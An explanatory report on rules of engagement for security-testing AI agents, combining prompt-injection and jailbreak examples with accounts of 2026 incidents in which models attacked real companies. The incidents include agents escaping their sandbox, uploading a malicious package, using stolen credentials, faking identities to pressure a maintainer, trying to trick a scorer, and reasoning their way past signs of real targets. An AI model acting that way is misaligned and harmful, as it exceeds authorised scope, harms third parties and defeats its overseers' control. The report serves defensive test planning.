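# Rules of engagement for security testing of AI agents that act with real permissions

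## What are rules of engagement, and what changes when the system under test can act?

Rules of engagement are the written terms that the parties to a security test agree on before it begins. They specify which systems the testers may access, which techniques they may use, what hours they may work, whom they must call when something breaks, and what conditions require them to stop.

Testers need rules of engagement because a good security test is hard to tell from an attack. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. These tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide as Special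 Publication 800-115, with a template for rules of engagement in an appendix.

Red teaming is a related practice in which a team plays the adversary against a whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's team does this for AI. The paper distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which scores many models on a fixed set of prompts and so measures only harms that somebody has already defined. A red team works on one product in its actual setting and looks for failures that no dataset covers. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure without meaning harm.

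### Agents, tools and side effects

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a request for information on agent security, NIST (2026) describes these systems as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. A tool call is a request from the agent to a program or service, such as "send this email" or "issue this refund". An agent has real permissions when the credentials behind its tool calls work on live accounts, data or services. A side effect is any change a tool call makes outside the test.

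Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. A customer can type it straight into a chat window. In the indirect form, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker plants the instructions in data that the agent will read later, such as an email, a website or a code repository. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, an assistant summarizes a user's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish a system's instructions from the data they process.

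Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads and handles customers' messages. The agent can email customers, refund up to $200, edit customer records, and book couriers through a carrier's interface. These are ordinary permissions, but using any of them affects people who have no part in a test.

| Power | What one tool call does | Who could feel it, besides the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | Sends a message from the shop's own address | The recipient, who may act on it; anyone whose details the message reveals |
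| Refund up to $200 | Moves the shop's money to a customer | The customer, who may spend money the shop later wants back; the payment provider |
| Edit a customer record | Changes an address, a name or an order note | The customer; staff who rely on the record; a stranger who receives the next parcel |
| Book a courier | Places an order with another company | The carrier and its driver; the people at the collection and delivery addresses |

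### What the rules contain in ordinary security testing

Scarfone and colleagues say every test plan should cover the scope, who may conduct the test, the logistics, how testers handle sensitive data, and what happens in an incident. Rules of engagement include the same information and also permit acts that the organization's policies usually forbid, such as compromising a server. As Scarfone and colleagues define them, the rules give the team authority "to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions".

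The template begins with the test's purpose, boundaries, assumptions and known risks. A section on logistics names the testers and their contacts at the organization, and sets the testing hours, locations and equipment. It also lists the network addresses of the testers' machines, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. The next section, on communications, includes the criteria for halting the test, the steps to take if it damages the network or a real intruder appears partway through, and the process for resuming. The parties then list the systems in scope and put any systems that nobody may test on a separate "exclude list". They state whether testers may create or change files, and what happens to those files afterwards. The template then covers data handling and reporting. At least the test team leader and the organization's senior management sign the last page.

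Some of the advice accompanying the template is stricter than its headings suggest. Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions worded "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". Testers need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the rules. If someone else owns part of the network, they usually have to consent in writing too. Testers should record each test's time, type, tool and commands, partly so they can respond if they are later accused of breaking something.

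This form is still in use. GovRAMP, a US body that checks the security of cloud services for state and local governments, attaches a rules-of-engagement template to its penetration test requirements. Security firms include numeric limits in theirs. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits password spraying (trying common passwords across many accounts) to one attempt per account per hour.

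A limit of that sort works because the tester controls the rate. The most important safeguard in the 2008 guide also depends on the tester's control. Testers can design a penetration test to stop just before an action that would cause damage. Both measures assume that the person bound by the rules also performs the dangerous step.

### What changes with an agent

The tester's last step is to send a message to the shop's agent. The model then chooses a tool call, and the tool executes it with the shop's credentials. The tester has no chance to pause before the damaging step unless someone has built one in. The model may also choose an action the tester didn't intend. For example, a message meant to extract a refund might instead cause the agent to send an apology to the wrong customer or a courier to someone's address.

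Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that one must assume a language model that receives untrusted input can produce arbitrary output. Listing what the testers will not do therefore does little to restrict what the agent will do. The scope has to start from everything the agent's credentials permit, because that is the realistic boundary of the test. If the shop wants no courier bookings during the test, it has to block them in the software between the model and the carrier, because the agent could still make one whatever the testers promise.

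The agent's credentials also come from several parties. The shop supplies access to its mailbox and customer database, the payment provider issues the key for refunds, and the carrier grants an account on its booking interface. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can misuse these credentials through the agent without stealing them. Security researchers call a program that is tricked into misusing its legitimate authority a confused deputy. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) applies the idea to agents and points out that the attack can succeed while the servers, accounts and tools all remain uncompromised. The established practice of listing the testers' network addresses also fails here, because the carrier sees a normal booking from a normal customer account and can't tell that it is a test.

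If nobody has to break in, the parties need another way to decide when an attack has succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting a penetration when an adversary can feasibly induce behavior that violates an operational objective, under a stated model of what the adversary can do. The objective has to be specific, and for the shop it might be that the agent issues no refund without a qualifying order. A wrong refund that no attacker induced is then a quality fault, and a planted message that makes the agent draft a strange reply but issue no refund shows only susceptibility. If the parties agree on the objective before testing, the testers also know when they have enough evidence and can stop testing the live system.

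One success or failure is often not enough, because the same input can lead to different actions on different runs, so testers repeat it. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers at what is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation repeated their attacks. The models in those tests are now old, but the statistical point does not depend on them.

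Suppose an attack on the shop's agent works in 2% of runs. A single run would miss the weakness 98% of the time, but 100 independent runs would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of at least one success. If the attack never succeeds in 100 runs, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success.

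With real permissions, each of those runs can have side effects. If 300 runs each issue one refund at the shop's $200 limit, the refunds total $60,000. Even the runs in which the attack failed may have sent 300 emails. Per-action limits therefore do little to bound a test, so the rules also need to cap the total money, messages and bookings.

Testing an agent is also more likely than ordinary testing to cause the harm it is meant to detect. A tester who gains administrator rights on a server has proved the point and can stop before deleting anything, but showing that an agent will pay out money means getting it to make the payment. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) gives an example in which the security company's own automated tester told a financial assistant to activate "Developer Mode" and described a withdrawal as a speed test. The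 assistant withdrew $900 without asking for further authorization, and returned a transaction number and a new balance.

Palo Alto Networks' account calls for some caution because the company sells the tool that produced the finding. It calls the withdrawal real and irreversible but does not say whose money it was or in which environment the agent ran. A transaction number in a chat reply would look the same in a simulation. If the withdrawal was real, the test itself caused the kind of loss it was meant to warn about.

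The agent's reply is also a poor record of what happened, since a compliant answer can accompany a harmful tool call. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore ask testers to keep the tool-call traces, the agent's permissions, the authorization checks and the downstream effects, along with the number of trials and the model version. The 2008 guide's log of the tester's commands would omit the agent's actions and their effects.

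### Two kinds of test

People use "AI red teaming" and "AI penetration testing" for two different exercises. One looks for weaknesses in a deployed agent, such as the shop's, and can harm customers and suppliers through the agent's business tools. The other measures how well a model can attack other systems, usually to learn how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands or how useful it would be to a security team. The main danger in this second exercise is that the model reaches a system whose owner didn't agree to the test, as happened in 2026.

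Testers looking for weaknesses have to adapt their attacks during the test. When NIST tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model resisted older hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor had, but new attacks written for it raised the success rate sharply. Because the parties can hardly list every input in advance, they can authorize a class of inputs and set precise limits on the test's effects.

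Tests of attack skill are more like the engagements of 2008, except that the tester is now a model. The instructions in *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous penetration-testing agents, resemble a short set of rules of engagement. The model may attack only the declared web address and the paths under it. It must not attempt destructive actions, denial of service or bulk theft of data, and it must treat whatever the target returns as evidence, never as instructions. Scarfone and colleagues expect testers to discuss questions about scope with the organization's contact, but *ATOBench* forbids the model to ask the user for clarification during a run, so the scope for an unattended model has to be complete before the run starts.

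The rules also need technical enforcement, because the model may not follow a rule written in its prompt. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, NIST found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. This compromised the measurement but harmed nobody. It shows that a model with internet access can go outside the exercise.

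Agents can do more harm on a live network, where a large scan can slow a service people rely on and a database attack can destroy records. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which agents attacked such a network. One researcher watched the agents' steps at all times and could end the session, while a member of the target's IT department monitored the network. No agent left the scope, which is encouraging, but an observer can only stop actions that are slow enough to notice in time.

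Much of what the two kinds of test require is the same:

- written authority from the owner of every system that the model's actions can reach, with everything else out of reach
- a scope that names exclusions as well as targets, and totals as well as limits per action
- enforcement in software outside the model
- a timed record of every tool call and its result
- a person who watches and can halt the test, and a contact on the receiving side who knows that it is under way
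- agreed stop conditions, terms for resuming, and rules for the data that the test collects.

The shop has to think hardest about the customers and the carrier its tools can affect, whereas a laboratory that measures attack skill has to think first about the network connection. Sometimes a single test raises both concerns. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) treats the attacking agent itself as a target, since the systems it probes can feed it hostile text. If the shop hires an automated attacker to test its support agent, each model has tools and reads what the other writes, so the rules have to bind both.

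## What happened when AI security tests reached real systems in 2026?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went outside cybersecurity tests and acted on real companies, accounts and people. All of these tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret data (the flag) on another machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. The testers had switched off or reduced safeguards used in the released products, such as classifiers that detect and block misuse, to measure what the models could do without them.

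The first case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, and Anthropic then began searching the records of its own tests.

### Anthropic's review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. All three took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that tests models for several AI developers.

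Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, also calls it a misconfiguration, and says neither company knew about the open connection. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. A model that came across a real company had therefore been told to attack, had been told that everything was simulated, and had no list of permitted targets.

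In the first incident, Irregular's fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

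In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a reference to a software package that did not exist, wrote a malicious package with that name, and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its efforts to open an account there included trying to obtain money for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

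The third incident involved an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular detected any of the three incidents at the time. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organizations before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had detected the activity.

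In September, Anthropic (2026) corrected this account in a longer assessment, adding a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. The AI agents Anthropic used for the July search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The total is now seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It says it has notified all affected parties. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post did not mention.

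Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behavior. In July it said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. In its new assessment, Anthropic finds biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

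The evidence for this comes partly from reruns. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed what they saw:

- Mythos 5 went on attacking when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the stop may have been luck.
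- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The result for Opus 4.7 suggests that a clear statement of authority can change what some models do, but it would be a weak safeguard on its own. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply to real systems.

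### Other developers' tests with Irregular

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published it on 4 August. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment left them connected. The fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says that the affected parties have been informed but does not say when.

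Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. It did not name the company that the model broke into or say when anyone informed it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the model had also changed that company's internal system. Meta promised a full retrospective. Its public statement does not give the model's instructions, so the case is hard to compare closely with Anthropic's.

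Google's case was older but became public last. In May, Irregular tested a Gemini model on a capture-the-flag exercise involving fictional companies, again with unintended internet access. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In the other two breaches, the model searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) also quotes her as saying that Google made sure the three companies knew, though she gave no date.

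Irregular informed the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches publicly only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because Gemini had stopped itself each time, so its safety checks had worked as intended. This isn't very reassuring, because Gemini had already entered three companies' systems by the time it stopped, and Anthropic's reruns show that a model that stops once may carry on the next time.

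Irregular says the Meta and Google cases involved the same problem as the others, so the cases from its tests are better understood as one fault that affected four developers than as four independent failures.

Accounts differ on what went wrong. OpenAI says the test was meant to be isolated from the internet. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the test environment had internet access to make the test realistic. According to this account, the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each had its own expectations of how the test would run.

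This difference matters when drafting rules of engagement. A technician can find a wrong setting by trying to connect to an outside address. But if one party chose the setting without telling the other, the technician may assume the connection is intended.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks) in AISI's own research environment. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the ranges the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

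Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

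OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. It reused a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI says the setup did not work and there is no evidence that an outside system contacted it.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert. That was much faster than in the tests with Irregular, but the activity had started three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. AISI and GitHub worked together to inform the users the agents had contacted.

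AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. It can't yet say when the agents recognized that they were acting on real people.

Agents went outside the intended scope partly because of an error in the prompt, which in a number of runs led them to conclude that no solution existed within that scope. But they also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

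Mythos 5 took the other 17 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs (3%). Even this comparison is unreliable, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but they broke through the boundary meant to contain them. OpenAI was running them in its own research environment on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. That service was Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

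According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 8 July agents began using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined the credentials with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to get into its production infrastructure, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the research model did most of the damage.

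METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, examines why the agents did this. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, in which the software could not be broken into through the specified vulnerability. They started looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the models were after the test solutions, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

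OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down, and investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

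Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI's report, in early July the incident responders did not grasp the significance of the message board. The evaluation needed a stop condition that on-call staff could recognize and had the authority to apply.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine its agents' activity. The next day they asked Hugging Face to replace credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' likely role that day, a week after the intrusion ended, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

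METR's account is the most independent one, but it also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices analyzing about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period under review, which excluded the events in May, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

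### Why the boundaries failed

| Cause | Where it occurred | How it led outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding between partners | Anthropic with Irregular; also OpenAI with Irregular, according to Axios' source | The companies did not share a correct understanding of whether the agents had internet access |
| Wrong configuration | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google with Irregular | Machines meant for a closed simulation could connect to the internet |
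| Names that collided with real ones | The Opus 4.7 runs; OpenAI with Irregular; one of the three Google breaches | A search for the fictional target led to a real company |
| Internet access allowed on purpose | AISI | Agents received access for downloading tools and used it to open accounts and contact people |
| A boundary that the agents broke | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software |

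Some of these causes are harmless alone. For example, a fictional company in a sealed network can share a real company's name without affecting anyone. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the shared name mattered because the network was open and the model had no list of permitted targets.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The other cases give reasons for doubt, because AISI's prompt did define a scope and OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside theirs. A clear scope is still worth writing because it removes one excuse for attacking a real company and may deter some models, but it can't replace a network that blocks connections to systems outside it.

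The online shop's support agent most resembles the AISI case, because the shop has to leave its connections to customers and its carrier open for the agent to work. Testing the agent could also repeat the name collision on a small scale. If testers invent a customer with a plausible email address, the address may belong to a real person, who will then receive whatever the agent sends.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

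The Anthropic and AISI figures can't be used to calculate how often agents leave a test. Six runs out of Anthropic's 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 is about one in 12. Such a large gap probably reflects which runs each organization counted and how it set up its tests. Anthropic's figure was also too low because the first search missed a case.

Both figures come from models with reduced safeguards and instructions to attack something. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and says the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but its basic point is reasonable, because a support agent has no instruction to break into anything. But a support agent also starts with working credentials, which the models in these tests had to find, steal or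 guess. An ordinary product test could therefore go wrong either more often or less often than these did.

The list of cases is also probably incomplete, because most of the information comes from the organizations responsible. Google commented on its case only after a newspaper reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents attacked a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. It isn't clear that this happened during a security test. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. Even the developers may not know about some cases, since Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts.

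## What do the published testing guides say about real actions?

Several published guides to red teaming AI systems describe attacks in detail but contain much less about what the test may do to other people. A team testing an agent with real permissions needs to know who must authorize the test, where to run it, how to handle actions that can't be undone, and how to stop the test and reverse its effects.

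Two of the four guides come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) introduces the testing of generative AI in general and has a short appendix on agents. Its *AI security testing* is a chapter of the AI Exchange, an online reference on AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance, another nonprofit, published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which deals only with agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers systems built on language models.

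The three guides with publication dates appeared between January and May 2025, more than a year before Hugging Face announced its breach. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it will keep revising its guide, but the newest version on the guide's page is 1.10, from March 2025.

OWASP has since added a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which also covers agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, announced on 1 July that version 1.0 was a draft open for public comment. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page also lists the Manual as "Version 1.0" but doesn't mention a comment period, so it's unclear whether that text is final. A team that refers to the Manual in a contract should attach the copy it used.

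There is no finished international standard yet. ISO/IEC 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is a planned technical specification on planning and carrying out red teaming of AI systems. It has been at stage 20.00, where a committee registers a new project, since 15 April 2025. The German standards body, DIN, also lists it as an approved work item in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

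### Authorization

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide gives the fullest account of who approves a test. The system's managers or the security department send management a proposal covering the test's purpose, schedule, cost and team, and management decides whether to go ahead. Before running its attack scenarios, the team checks them for ethical, legal and social problems. If it drops a high-risk scenario because of such a problem, it should still describe the scenario in its report. For example, if the shop won't let its agent book real couriers during the test, the report should list courier abuse as an untested risk, because readers might otherwise assume that the agent passed.

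When the system depends on another company's service, the institute tells the red team to comply with that service's terms of use. It also tells the team to notify organizations whose systems the attacks may affect, and to give them the content, schedule and likely impact of the test. The shop would therefore warn the carrier, but NIST's 2008 guide usually calls for written consent from the owners of other systems. If the carrier's terms forbid false bookings, the shop also needs an exception to those terms before it can test.

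The institute recommends that a contract with outside testers cover confidential information, security measures and audits, and forbid subcontracting. It also suggests a clause on "indemnification or the disclaimer of liability" for problems that arise during the exercise. Such a clause can settle who pays when the shop and its testers cause a loss, but it doesn't bind the carrier or the customers, who haven't signed it.

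OWASP calls rules of engagement "the cornerstone of safe and effective testing" and lists the topics they should address, including "Necessary permissions from stakeholders". The list does not specify who counts as a stakeholder, what form the permission should take, or what happens if someone refuses. The shop's head of customer service is clearly a stakeholder, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether the payment provider is one. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP warns against using real user data without consent and anonymization. That rule covers the data testers bring into a test, but it doesn't settle whether they may let an agent email a customer or change an address.

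The AI Exchange's general approach to testing starts with defining objectives and scope, which should fit the organization's compliance and risk requirements. Neither this approach nor the section on agents specifies who must approve a test.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, "authorization" mainly refers to what the agent is allowed to do, not to the testers' permission to run the test. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a third-party summary, describes the first of the guide's twelve threat categories as testing whether an attacker can take control of an agent or extend its permissions. A team could test this thoroughly without having permission to run the test. The summary divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting, and lists no step for obtaining permission.

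### Actions that nobody can undo

OWASP's AI Exchange lists four factors for ranking the severity of a finding: whether the effect is irreversible, how far the agent can act by itself, whether the effect persists across sessions, and whether it can spread to other agents. Testers normally rank severity after an attack has succeeded. They could also consider irreversibility when planning a test, because an irreversible effect makes the test dangerous as well as the finding severe.

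Planning matters because some of the attacks in the Exchange have irreversible effects. For systems that trigger actions, the Exchange suggests that testers try to abuse an email tool to send out sensitive data. If the shop's agent sends a real customer's details to an outside address, the data has leaked even though the attack was a test. The Exchange also tells testers to run the test several times and not to dismiss high-impact outcomes just because they are rare. With a live email tool, each run can send another email that nobody can take back.

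The guides also differ on attacks that use up resources. The appendix on agents in OWASP's guide includes "exhausting API quotas", which means using up all the requests a service allows. If the shop's testers did this to the carrier's interface, real customers' parcels might go uncollected. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises against such attacks on commercial services that limit queries, partly to protect other users. It allows them on open-source or in-house components that only the organization uses. The institute's rule is better for an agent, because the shop can accept a risk to its own service but not to the carrier's.

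The same OWASP appendix lists "introducing tampered dependencies", which means giving a system altered versions of the software packages it relies on. Testers can do this safely with a private package registry, but on a public registry strangers may install the package, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded one to PyPI.

The Japanese guide contains a useful idea for avoiding irreversible actions, although the institute does not present it that way. Before the test, the parties choose a "confirmation level". The testers may point out that an attack is possible, provide evidence that it is likely to succeed, or confirm that it actually succeeds. For the refund tool, the levels could work as follows:

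1. The testers show that nothing compares a refund request with an order.
2. They record the agent requesting an unjustified $200 refund, which the software stops before payment.
3. They let the payment go through.

The shop can usually learn what it needs to know from the second level, because its payment records already show that approved refunds reach customers. The institute's factors for choosing a level include available tools and expertise, licensing, and the load on the test environment. They do not include reversibility, which is probably the shop's best reason to stop at the second level.

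In one of the institute's sample scenarios, testers check whether a system executes harmful operating-system commands that its model has generated, and then investigate the damage "to the LLM system or the entire service". This test is reasonable on a disposable copy, but on the live system it could shut down the business. The team chooses the test environment in a separate step, so whoever approves the scenario should approve the environment at the same time.

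### Rollback and stopping

OWASP's rules-of-engagement list includes "Rollback capabilities" but does not explain what the team should be able to roll back. In software, the term usually means returning a system to an earlier state. The shop could restore its customer database from a backup to undo the agent's changes, but this would also erase any genuine changes customers had made since the backup. Reversing a refund in the shop's records would not recover the money, and the shop's books would no longer match the payment provider's. Rollback also can't undo an email that has been delivered or a visit a courier has already made.

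The word "rollback" also appears in OWASP's appendix on agents, where testers check whether a system can recover from false information planted in its knowledge base. Because this tests a feature of the product, a team could report that it had "tested rollback" and still have no plan for reversing the effects of its own testing.

OWASP's list also contains escalation, emergency and incident response procedures, but it gives no conditions for stopping. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells the red team to agree on "the stop/go criteria", the expected damage, and the procedures for fixing unexpected behavior. It also says the team should know how to respond if a real attack happens during the exercise, so that staff don't confuse the two.

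The institute does not supply sample criteria, so the team has to write its own, and they have to be precise. With a criterion such as "stop if anything unusual happens", OpenAI's on-call staff would still have had to make the same judgment about the scanning alert in June. "Stop if any agent contacts an address that is not on the list" would have been easier to apply.

The institute tells testers to notify the system's managers after the attacks and ask them to suspend or delete temporary accounts and restore any defenses they had relaxed. These steps undo the preparations for the test, but not anything an agent did during it. This is probably because the institute developed version 1.10 by testing a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Such a system may reveal a secret, but it doesn't take actions that would need to be reversed, such as issuing a refund or booking a courier.

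The Manual's last phase is called "Post-Engagement & Remediation". According to NeuralTrust, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and add successful attacks to the automated checks that run when developers change the software. This is good practice for a chatbot, but it creates a new risk for an agent with real permissions. If the checks use the shop's live refund key, an attack that the shop believes it has blocked will issue another refund whenever the fix fails. The shop should therefore give the checks credentials that cannot move money, and its rules of engagement should cover the checks even after the testers have left.

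According to the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summary, the Alliance's guide ends with reporting and has no separate clean-up phase. The guide suggests measuring the "time to containment for identified vulnerabilities", which shows how quickly defenders deal with a weakness but not how quickly testers could halt their own test. Testers should measure their halting time too, before the first attack.

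### Production settings or isolation?

The guides conflict most clearly on the test environment. OWASP's AI Exchange tells testers to use "the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions, and configuration as used in production". *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summarizes the Cloud Security Alliance's preparation phase as calling for "protected/isolated testing environments". Readers are likely to encounter both instructions, because the Exchange recommends the Alliance's guide as the "primary methodology" for red teaming agents and describes it as a joint work.

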